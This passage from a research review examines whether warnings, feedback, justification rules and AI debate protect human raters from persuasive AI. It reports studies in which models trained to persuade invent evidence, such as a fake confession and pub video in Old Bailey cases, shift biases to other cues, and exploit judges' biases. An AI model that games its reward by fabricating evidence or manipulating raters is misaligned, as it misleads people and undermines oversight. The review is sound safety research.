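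Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found much the same thing in Britain. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked with a GPT-5.6 chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without any disclosure, people moved 12.6 points towards the policy. Telling them they were talking to an AI made no difference (13.1 points), probably because 98% of people worked that out without a label. When the researchers also told people that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinions and to hide this goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

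That chatbot was also an optimized persuader in a weak sense, because its instructions were the most effective ones from an earlier British experiment. But the earlier researchers had chosen them for their effect on people who had received no such disclosure, and nobody then looked for the instructions that work best on people who had received one. The chatbot's server had no information about which participants had seen the disclosure, so the chatbot could respond only to what people typed.

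Orchinik and Rand also prompted their models to persuade and did not train them on the people they talked to, so neither experiment included re-optimization. People who have read that a model may emphasize one side will look for one-sidedness, so a model that learned from their reactions could include a weak point for the other side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. Someone who rates answers all day would get used to it quickly.

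The larger limitation is that both experiments measured attitudes on contested questions. Whether a country should raise its minimum wage has no correct answer, so people whose attitudes changed less were not necessarily judging better. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that they did not establish whether the warning makes people more discerning or only more sceptical.

### Counterarguing or general resistance

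How useful a warning would be to a developer depends on how it works. If it makes people look for flaws, it may help them tell true claims from false ones, because false claims have more flaws. If it makes people resist whatever the source says, they will doubt true and false claims alike.

Psychologists have studied this as "forewarning" since the 1960s. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined these experiments, nearly all of which warned people about a message that opposed their own views. In 17 studies that measured attitudes after the message, warned people were persuaded less than unwarned people by 0.38 standard deviations. The warned people still moved a little towards the message, as Orchinik and Rand's participants did.

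The evidence favours the explanation that warnings work by prompting people to counterargue. When experimenters distracted people between the warning and the message, the warning had no reliable effect, and when they asked people to write down their thoughts in between, resistance tended to be stronger. Warnings that announced an intention to persuade did about as well as warnings that gave only the topic and the position (0.45 and 0.42 standard deviations). Orchinik and Rand's general and specific warnings also had similar effects. These results count against a rival theory that people resist because they resent an attempt to limit their freedom, which predicts that announcing the intention should work best. Wood and Quinn caution that few of the experiments measured motives directly, so resentment may still play some part.

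Similarly, chatbot users who knew the chatbot's purpose said they had looked harder for flaws and argued back more in their heads than those who saw only the AI label, but they were not reliably angrier. In the chats, 15.5% of those who knew the purpose openly disagreed at least once, compared with 7.1% of people who saw no disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing only after measuring attitudes, so they could not show that counterarguing caused the smaller shift in attitudes.

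However, Wood and Quinn describe warned people who counterargue as defending the views they already hold, by thinking of points in favour of them and against the message, rather than checking the message neutrally. People will do this even when their views are wrong.

A rater of the engineer's letter may be at a disadvantage because they have no view to defend. In six experiments that compared topics of high and low personal importance, warnings produced strong resistance on the important topics (0.92 standard deviations) and none on the others. For example, students resisted when a proposed university policy would affect them soon, but not when it was years away. Strong feelings may not be essential, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants rated their issues at only about 43 out of 100 for importance. But a rater who is paid by the task and short of time is more like the distracted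 and uninvolved participants than the engaged ones. Accountability might supply the missing motivation, but none of these experiments combined it with a warning.

Raters also have less prior knowledge to use against a misleading answer. Most adults have heard arguments on both sides of the minimum wage, so a warning can prompt them to recall the ones the chatbot left out. Orchinik and Rand's warning about selective information describes what Wen and colleagues' trained models did when they picked genuine lines that seemed to support a wrong answer. But a rater who suspects this still has to search 4,000 words for the line the model left out.

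Some studies also tested true or beneficial messages, and their results on discernment are mixed. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play through the training of a language model. Afterwards they were harder to persuade in both ethical and unethical scenarios, which the researchers interpret as general resistance. But in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that a briefing on common misinformation tactics improved people's discernment on unfamiliar claims and left their belief in true ones unchanged. However, nobody rewrote those claims to avoid the tactics in the briefing.

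In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested a chatbot that argued people out of conspiracy theories, so the evidence was on its side. Telling people beforehand that it would try to change their minds did not noticeably weaken its effect, but removing its factual arguments did. This could mean that warned people resist weak arguments and still yield to strong ones, which is what a developer would want. But unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, this one did not suggest that the chatbot might be biased. Only 132 people received it, too few to detect a modest loss of persuasion. A fair comparison would give the same warning to people talking to a truthful chatbot and people talking to a misleading one.

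A developer could truthfully warn raters that training had favoured answers that win approval, but this applies equally to correct and wrong answers. When a model argues for one of two options, as in the reading task, a warning that only made raters more resistant would push them towards the other option, whether or not the model was right.

### Advisers that were always wrong

Raters who work with a model for weeks see how it behaves, in addition to any warnings they receive. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn from that experience. In the first three of their four experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot running GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to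 argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the correct answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table gives the share who switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question and feedback | Chatbot always right before | Chatbot always wrong before |
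|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the chatbot's influence. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In the last two rows, the chatbot argued for a false answer to students who had been about 95% sure of the true one, so those figures are false-positive rates. Feedback more than halved the rate for the chatbot that was always wrong, from 48% to 21%.

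Even with feedback, students did not fully act on what they had learned about the chatbot. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them took its answer on a question they were unsure about. They also could not tell why it was wrong, and thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them.

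Students without feedback noticed some errors. In the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them during the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But those who had resisted its false claims were no more wary of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Similarly, a rater who catches a fabricated quotation in a model's answer might reject that answer but still trust the next one.

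Discernment depended heavily on what people already knew. Across conversations from all four experiments, a chatbot arguing for the truth had an estimated advantage of only about one percentage point over one arguing for a falsehood when people were 50% confident in their own answer. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points. Raters who have read a fifth of a story will often be close to the 50% case. People who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade, but people who liked effortful thinking were, so a developer might consider that trait when hiring raters.

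Every student had read that the adviser "may not always be correct" and had been asked to think critically. They also had to give a reason for each final answer. Because everyone received the same instructions, the experiments cannot show whether these measures helped, but the measures clearly did not make up for missing feedback. The caution about errors resembles the ineffective AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study more than their disclosure of purpose, because most people already know that chatbots make mistakes.

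When a model is trained on ratings, the errors that survive tend to be the ones raters missed, even though nobody told the model to deceive. Neither "mistake" nor "instruction to mislead" quite describes these errors. A useful warning would have to explain how they arise, and no one appears to have tested one that does.

The students had no financial reason to be accurate and had only five short conversations, so paid raters might learn more. For the students in the table, the chatbot's record was also unusually easy to learn from because it was either always right or always wrong. The first two experiments also included students whose chatbot had been right half the time. In the first, these students were better at telling its true claims from its false ones than students whose chatbot had always been wrong, at least as measured by changes in their confidence. Jones and colleagues treat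 this result cautiously, but it suggests that some people discounted a chatbot that had always been wrong instead of weighing its arguments. A commercial model is also right much of the time, but each round of training changes where it goes wrong.

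## Models trained to persuade, and what they learn to use

The chatbots in the warning studies had instructions to change people's minds but had not been trained on the reactions of the people they talked to. When researchers have added that training, the models have become more persuasive and less truthful. Being more demanding may not protect listeners, since in one experiment the more demanding listener got more invented evidence.

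### Prosecutors rewarded for convincing a juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had already divided each trial transcript into separate items of evidence, such as a constable's account of finding stolen clothes. The prosecutor works only from this list, so any witness or document that appears in neither the list nor the charge is invented.

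A larger language model plays the juror. It sees the charge and the prosecutor's arguments, but not the list. After each of three rounds it gives a probability that the defendant is guilty and explains its view, and the prosecutor gets this reply before arguing again. If μ₀ is the juror's belief in guilt at the start and μ₃ its belief after the third round, the prosecutor's reward is

r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1f

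where f is a small bonus for a correctly formatted reply. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the arguments are true or the defendant guilty.

The researchers trained on 1,121 cases and tested on 100 others. They measured how far each model could move a juror who started at a 10% probability of guilt. Before training, the smaller of their two main models raised that probability to 59% on average, and the larger raised it to 47%. After 100 training steps, both raised it to about 96% on average, across cases that varied widely in strength.

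The number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models misreported real items more often and told the juror outright what to believe ("I urge you to update your belief"). They also invented more facts when selling house viewings and giving nutrition advice, two settings they had not trained on.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to find out which tactics the reward had favoured. They measured which of 42 tactics were associated with a larger change in belief, after adjusting for the strength of the case and the prosecutor's instructions. Misreporting, coercion and invention were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but so was plain logical argument. Honest tactics also worked, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones.

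The models probably invented some claims unintentionally. When the researchers showed them invented claims from the games and asked whether each was a true fact of the case, the models accepted more of them the longer they had trained, even though the inventions had become easier to recognize during training.

### Does a sceptical listener draw out more invention?

Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors against two versions of the juror. The neutral juror started at a 50% probability of guilt. The stubborn one started at 10% and was told to update reluctantly, ignore mere rhetoric and require "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence". After training, prosecutors invented at least one fact in 73% of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. If training against sceptical listeners causes models to invent facts, a protocol that makes raters harder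 to please could make a model less truthful.

One case shows how this might happen. George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the stubborn juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and noted the lack of "direct eyewitness testimony to the actual theft or a confession". In the second round, the prosecutor produced a confession in Gutteridge's handwriting and a surveillance video from the pub. The evidence list contained neither, and pubs had no video cameras in 1913, when the Old Bailey records end.

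Some arithmetic explains the incentive. Let L be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier it would be if the defendant were guilty than if he were innocent. For a juror who reasons by the rules of probability,

odds of guilt afterwards = L × odds of guilt before

Suppose the real evidence in a case has a strength of 20. The neutral juror starts at even odds and ends at 20 to 1, or 95%. The stubborn juror starts at 1 to 9 and ends at 20 to 9, or 69%. An honest prosecutor has only 0.05 of reward left to gain from the neutral juror and 0.31 from the stubborn one, so convincing fabricated evidence can gain about six times as much from the stubborn juror. Getting the stubborn juror to 90% takes evidence of strength 81, while the neutral one needs 9. A juror who also underreacts to evidence needs even more. One standard model that Cheng and colleagues describe represents underreaction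 by raising the strength of the evidence to a power below one. With a power of one half, the stubborn juror would need evidence of strength 6,561 to reach 90%.

This suggests that the starting belief could account for the whole difference. The prosecutor can earn more reward from a juror who starts far from its conclusion, whether or not that juror is otherwise sceptical. The stubborn juror's instructions combined a low starting belief, reluctance and a dislike of rhetoric, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The dislike of rhetoric may have had its own effect, because a prosecutor that earns no reward for eloquence has to offer facts.

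The juror's scepticism was also a poor match for a human rater's. Wei and colleagues told both versions of the juror that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". The stubborn juror could therefore doubt Gutteridge's guilt but not the note. Human raters who distrust a model's answer can also question whether a quotation is real.

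The juror also could not check the arguments for inventions. The same model played the juror and audited the games for forbidden tactics, which allows a comparison the experiment was not designed to make. As an auditor, the model had the evidence list and specific instructions to look for inventions, and human reviewers who went through 30 games agreed with 95% of its verdicts on the forbidden tactics. The auditing role did not require it to be more sceptical about guilt. As a juror, it had neither the list nor the instructions, and arguments full of inventions convinced it.

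The juror's explanations may have mattered as well. A stubborn juror had more objections to write down, and each one showed the prosecutor what was missing. Ordinary raters do not reply to a model halfway through its answer, but a developer who trained on raters' written reasons could recreate the problem over several rounds.

Finally, the juror was a model. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports only slight agreement between models' and people's judgments of persuasive arguments. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotional appeal. A handwritten confession might therefore persuade a model more than a person, and most people would dismiss the video.

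The comparison supports only the narrower claim that a listener who demands stronger evidence but cannot check it is likely to get more invented evidence, not a general claim about scepticism. Even this rests on two versions of one juror, and the neutral juror was given invented evidence in almost three quarters of games, so most of the problem occurs without a stubborn listener. The claim does fit a rater who has three minutes for 4,000 words, is accountable to a reviewer, and wants something specific to defend a verdict with. It has little bearing on a rater who has time to open the story.

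### Rules and penalties

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep the prosecutors honest. The simplest was to describe 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones in the prosecutor's instructions. Before training, this cut the use of forbidden tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Fine-tuning the models beforehand on examples of honest argument cut it further, by up to 45%. But the effect faded as the models trained only to change beliefs.

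In one game, a prosecutor listed the forbidden tactics in its reasoning, including false claims, and wrote that it would avoid them. Its argument then relied on an invented letter, dated 1 November 1849 and supposedly written a week before an assault that took place on 3 November. The charge gave the date of the assault, so the juror could have questioned the letter without the evidence list.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic that the auditor found in a game:

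r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1f − 0.3n

After 200 training steps, the smaller model used 57% fewer forbidden tactics per game and the larger one 55% fewer. Both still became more persuasive, but only by about 27% and 26%, whereas training on belief change alone had raised the smaller model's persuasiveness by three quarters. In the theft case, a model trained with the penalty and with honest examples argued from the constable's real testimony, and the stubborn juror's belief reached 82% by the second round. The true evidence was strong enough in that case, so the earlier model may not have needed the confession it invented.

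Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive tactics, such as dictating the juror's belief. Inventing and distorting evidence was harder to remove. One possible reason is that n in the formula counts kinds of tactic, so six inventions carry the same 0.3 penalty as one, and a model that has already invented a witness can invent a document with no further penalty. Coercive phrases are also easy to drop, since an argument loses little without "I urge you to update your belief", while a prosecutor with a weak case may have nothing to replace an invented confession.

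The researchers also trained models to recognize fabrications. The models became almost perfect at this but kept using about as many forbidden tactics as before.

A rating protocol could easily repeat this pattern. If it teaches raters to mark down bullying and overconfident phrasing, that phrasing will probably disappear quickly, because the model loses little by changing it. The developer might then mistake a politer model for a more honest one.

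### Pressure that moves to another cue

The four-cue example used made-up numbers to show a model giving up length and turning to quotations. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token (word fragment) in the answer. Under the heaviest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the problem.

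Confidence may have been the cue that increased because hedges take up words. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that all five reward models it tested preferred a blunt wrong answer to the same wrong answer prefaced with an admission of doubt. It also found that attempts to remove a bias can overcorrect. It compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct one of similar length, and then with a correct one more than twice as long. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was long.

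Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can fail to show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another cue or overcorrected, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Their proof constructs four situations with the same fixed answers, reward model and correction, and every score on the fixed set is identical in all four. The situations differ only in the model that the developer starts training from, yet the correction succeeds in one, overcorrects in another and moves the bias to another cue in the other two.

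The proof shows that this can happen but not how often, and published work does not settle the question either. Of 30 papers on correcting biases in this kind of training, Lamparth and colleagues found five in which true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve measured an improvement after optimization but did not track enough other features to rule out a shift from one cue to another. The remaining thirteen did not measure quality after optimization.

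These results concern reward models, but the same problem may arise with human raters, because requiring raters to justify their ratings also corrects the signal that trains the model. Examining a retrained model's answers can reveal a shift to other cues, but only if someone measures those cues.

### Persuading people with facts

Wei and colleagues used a machine as the juror, but models trained to persuade also influence people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political questions with 19 language models, which argued for 707 positions. Training for persuasion raised the models' effect on opinions by up to 51%, but also made their claims less accurate.

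The study's preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), describes the most effective method, a form of best-of-N selection. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. The table compares this method with other changes they tested, with persuasion measured as the shift in opinion on a 100-point scale.

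| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, not reliable | +4.9 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Instructing a model to use fabricated information | −0.7 points, not reliable | −2.5 points |

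Selection helped commercial models much less, with an average gain of 0.6 points. The researchers suspect those models' replies were too similar to give the reward model much to choose from.

The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation mattered most for persuasion. Telling models to argue from facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use storytelling, moral appeals or the other strategies, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The researchers estimated that the density of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

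The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. They made roughly six to seven false claims per conversation instead of one, and about three times as many true claims.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. The model instructed to fabricate was no more persuasive as a result, and across the experiments false claims added no persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, also warns against concluding that the falsehoods did the persuading. It suggests that a model under pressure to supply more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material.

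That explanation also fits the Old Bailey experiment, where each case had a short list of evidence and a stubborn juror wanted more than the list could provide. Political questions are different, because a model arguing about housing policy can find plenty of true facts for either side, while fewer true facts support a false conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that were free to lie could raise belief as well as lower it, but models instructed to give only accurate information were far less able to promote the theories. A wrong reading of a short story probably falls between political questions and conspiracy theories, since a model can often find a few lines that seem to support it.

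### Reasons ready to copy

No one has tested how having to justify a judgement affects people's response to answers dense with facts, so what follows is an inference. Participants in the political experiments moved towards the side with more facts even though they did not have to defend their opinions. Raters who take their written reasons from the answer, as some of Wen and colleagues' raters did, would find 22 to choose from in an answer with 22 claims. Training on those ratings would favour answers with more claims, and if the model ran out of true ones, some of the extra claims would be false.

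However, factual claims are the easiest part of an answer to check. A rater can look up whether a character slammed a door, but not whether a confident tone is justified. Raters may even be more likely to find an error in a denser answer. A rater who checks three claims at random has a 50% chance of finding the false one in an answer with six claims, and a 70% chance of finding at least one in an answer with 22 claims, seven of them false. Raters who check would therefore penalize the kind of density that the persuasion experiments produced, and training would push the model towards accuracy.

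If the model makes only one false claim among the 22 instead of seven, and the conclusion depends on that claim, the rater's chance of finding it drops to 14%. Optimization against raters who make only a few checks could therefore lead to answers in which nearly every claim is true, but which are no more likely to reach the right conclusion.

Shorter answers might help raters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models moved people's opinions about 4 points further than champion debaters who had practised against an AI opponent. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the models to the debaters' message length and writing speed, about 50 words every minute and a half. A cap on length would leave raters with fewer claims and a better chance of checking the important one. But it would correct only a single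 cue, as did the penalty that made the answers of Lamparth and colleagues' model shorter, more confident and less accurate.

How claims are chosen for checking may matter more than how many raters check. Raters who choose for themselves will tend to check the claims that best support the answer, and a model can learn to keep those true while inventing others. If the developer chooses at random, the model cannot learn which claims are safe to invent.

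## Human judges of debates written to exploit their biases

In a debate, two speakers, usually copies of the same AI model, argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their raters. Debate relies on the opponent usually picking a better claim to check than random selection would, because the opponent wins by finding the one that fails. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate should reward honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

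Debate is a form of consider-the-opposite in which someone else makes the opposing case. Lord and colleagues asked readers to imagine the opposing result themselves, which can backfire when alternatives are hard to imagine. In a debate about the engineer's letter, a second model would argue that she believed the letter was a forgery and quote the passage where she recognizes the handwriting, which a rater with three minutes might never reach. The judge would still have to weigh two cases made by speakers who are both trying to win.

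### When a second speaker helped

In the simplest form of debate, one model writes both cases. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied 80 crowd workers who checked factual claims. The workers trusted a model's explanation too much when it was wrong. They trusted wrong explanations less when the model explained both why the claim might be true and why it might be false, but workers who saw both explanations still did not significantly outperform people who used a search engine.

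Opposing arguments alone did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges who had not read the text saw one argument for each of two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, then added a round of counter-arguments, and the judges did about as well as people who saw no arguments.

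Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judges could not read the story, but the software marked genuine quotations from it, and they could continue the debate until they were satisfied. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, debate had no advantage (78% with debate, 80% with a single adviser).

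Better AI debaters changed that. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing one adviser, and 60% with no help. The speakers' arguments were already optimized, because a model standing in for the judge had picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

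Khan and colleagues also tested how the strength of this selection affected model judges. Stronger selection made the judges less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with two debaters. In the debates, the debater with the correct answer gained more from selection than the opponent did. So adaptation can help the developer if both sides adapt and the correct answer is easier to argue for.

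This result depended on quotations that the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right. When they removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate.

Two later experiments found that debate helped people answer questions about the real world more accurately. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that people with strong views about COVID-19 judged claims about it correctly 70% of the time after a debate and 60% after hearing one adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that a debate about unfamiliar technologies raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser did not improve it.

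In all of these experiments, the debaters argued as well as they could, but nobody had designed their arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether debate holds up against judges' cognitive biases.

### Four manipulations in four detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on debates written to exploit their biases in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four short mysteries with known solutions, such as the theft of a diamond necklace at a dinner party. In each debate, one AI speaker accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent character whom many readers of the story had suspected. Each side recounted the events, made its accusation and then answered the other, using only facts from the story. The judges read the debate but not the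 story.

Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulation, for a total of 68 debates. The 16 came from four manipulations, each applied to either side, in two versions. The researchers recruited 400 people online, who each judged one debate for $4.50 plus 50 cents if they chose the real culprit. They excluded 31 who had read implausibly fast or could not say what the story was about, which left 369.

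Across all four manipulations, judges' choices moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

| Manipulation | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards it, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one of its opening points and measured other evidence against it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
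| Fallacies | Relied on a flawed form of argument, such as distorting the opponent's claim | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with a second reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect. Only about 75 people judged each kind, and the four estimates are too close together and too uncertain to rank. The largest estimate, for longer speeches, is also the hardest to attribute to bias, because those speeches contained an additional reason based on facts from the story. Judges may have been sensible to give that reason some weight.

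Compared with the plain debates, the manipulations helped only the second speaker. In the plain debates, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker. That share was 67% when the first speaker used a manipulation and 50% when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point average is half the gap between the last two figures. The manipulations may mostly have cancelled an advantage that the first speaker already had. However, only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 71% could easily be several points too high.

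Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because each story was always debated in the same order. The comparison is between two pairs of stories, and the first pair may have been easier.

### What the opponent could not do

Judges were right in about 51% of the plain debates, no better than chance. With so few verdicts, the true figure could be from about 40% to 63%, but it is clearly lower than the 88% that Khan and colleagues measured.

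The way Liu and colleagues built their debates probably explains much of the difference. They gave each speaker a plan that specified which facts to use and what each sentence should do, with equal numbers of reasons for both sides. Khan and colleagues' debaters could search the whole story for quotations, so the debater with the correct answer usually had more evidence to find. Making the sides more comparable suits a study of rhetoric, but it removes most of the advantage that the correct side is supposed to have in a debate.

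With these judges, a debater would therefore have gained almost nothing from arguing the right side (51% against 50%), but 8.6 points from using a manipulation. Training a model on such verdicts would reward the manipulation much more than being right.

The researchers also rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches. This isolates the effect of the manipulation, but it means that no opponent pointed out that "a localized temporal inconsistency" just meant that a witness had got a time wrong. A trained opponent might learn to do that. It might also learn to use jargon itself, and the effects of each side's jargon could then cancel, leaving the verdict to depend on other differences between the speakers. Khan and colleagues' optimization helped judges when it applied to both sides, while Liu and colleagues tested an advantage held by only one side.

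The experiment also had no judges who heard a manipulated speaker alone. It therefore shows that an opposing case does not make judges immune to these manipulations, but not whether it weakens them. A single manipulative adviser might have shifted judges by much more than 8.6 points, so we can't calculate how much of the benefit of hearing an opposing case remains.

### Six models as stand-ins for the judges

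Liu and colleagues filtered the manipulated debates that their model wrote. A language model first graded the quality of both sides' arguments, and the researchers rewrote any debate in which either side scored too low. Six other models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then judged the manipulated debate and the plain one. The researchers kept the manipulated debate only if at least one of the six switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version.

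This is a mild form of optimization against a stand-in for the rater. It resembles best-of-N selection, except that the researchers accepted any version that passed instead of choosing the most persuasive of many. The study therefore involves more optimization than the debiasing experiments, which used fixed items, but less than retraining a model on raters' own verdicts.

The filter guaranteed a large effect on the models, since moving even one model in six is a shift of 17 points. Counting the published verdicts for all 64 manipulated debates gives an average shift of 25 points among the models, and people shifted about a third as much. Some of that drop is normal, because a filter also lets through versions that moved a model by luck. People and models also differ in what persuades them. Khan and colleagues found that two debaters ranked far apart by model judges did about equally well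 with human judges.

The figure for people could therefore underestimate what a model could achieve by adapting to human verdicts, because nobody selected debates for their effect on people. It could also overestimate this, because the opponent did not adapt. The researchers told the model which manipulations to use, so the experiment does not show whether a model would discover them in training.

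Using more judges would not necessarily solve the problem. Khan and colleagues raised human accuracy after debates from 88% to as much as 98% by combining several judges' verdicts, and Carro and colleagues also got their best results from voting. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but it can amplify a bias they share. If a manipulation raised every judge's chance of choosing the manipulated side from 50% to 58.6%, a majority of five independent judges would choose that side 66% of the time, nearly doubling the effect.

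Keeping only confident verdicts would have improved the data in one study and made it slightly worse in another. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the manipulation.

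### Judges who spotted the manipulated side

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of the 297 who had read a manipulated debate, 88 (30%) correctly identified the manipulated side. Those 88 judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Judges were asked about bias only after giving their verdicts, so the results don't establish that noticing a trick helps people resist it, or that developers should teach raters to look for tricks. Rejecting a speaker's case may make someone readier to call that speaker biased. People also often reported bias that wasn't there, with 49% noticing some in the plain debates, compared with 55% in the manipulated ones.

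Spotting the manipulated side also did not make judges more accurate. Those who spotted it were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. The manipulated side was accusing the real culprit in half of the debates, so judges who marked it down lost about as many correct verdicts as they gained. A warning that makes raters resist whatever a model argues has the same problem, which would be less serious if models used tricks mainly when they were wrong. Being familiar with the particular manipulation did not protect judges either.

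### Judges who wrote about physical evidence

Two thirds of the judges also chose to explain their verdicts, and Liu and colleagues sorted 242 explanations by the kind of evidence each relied on most. Judges who relied on physical evidence, such as marks on a carpet, were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for the rest. The researchers suggest that directing judges' attention to such evidence might help them.

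Most of that difference comes from the necklace story. Fiona Duncan, the thief, wore pointed heels that left dents in the carpet. Of the judges who relied on physical evidence in that story, 29 of 34 accused her, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of the others suspected a retired colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did worse, with 63% right compared with 76% of the rest. Only three explanations from the other two stories, which were the hardest, relied on physical evidence.

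Looking for physical evidence helped when the decisive clue was physical, but it did not protect judges from the manipulations. When one side used a manipulation, judges who relied on physical evidence chose that side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who gave an explanation.

Under a justification requirement, every judge would have to write reasons, including the third who chose not to write these optional explanations, and would know this before reading. Knowing beforehand made the difference in Tetlock's murder-trial experiment. Liu and colleagues' judges explained themselves after choosing, so some may only have been defending their choice. Rahman and colleagues required a written justification from every judge, including those who heard only one adviser, so the requirement's effect can't be determined from their results.

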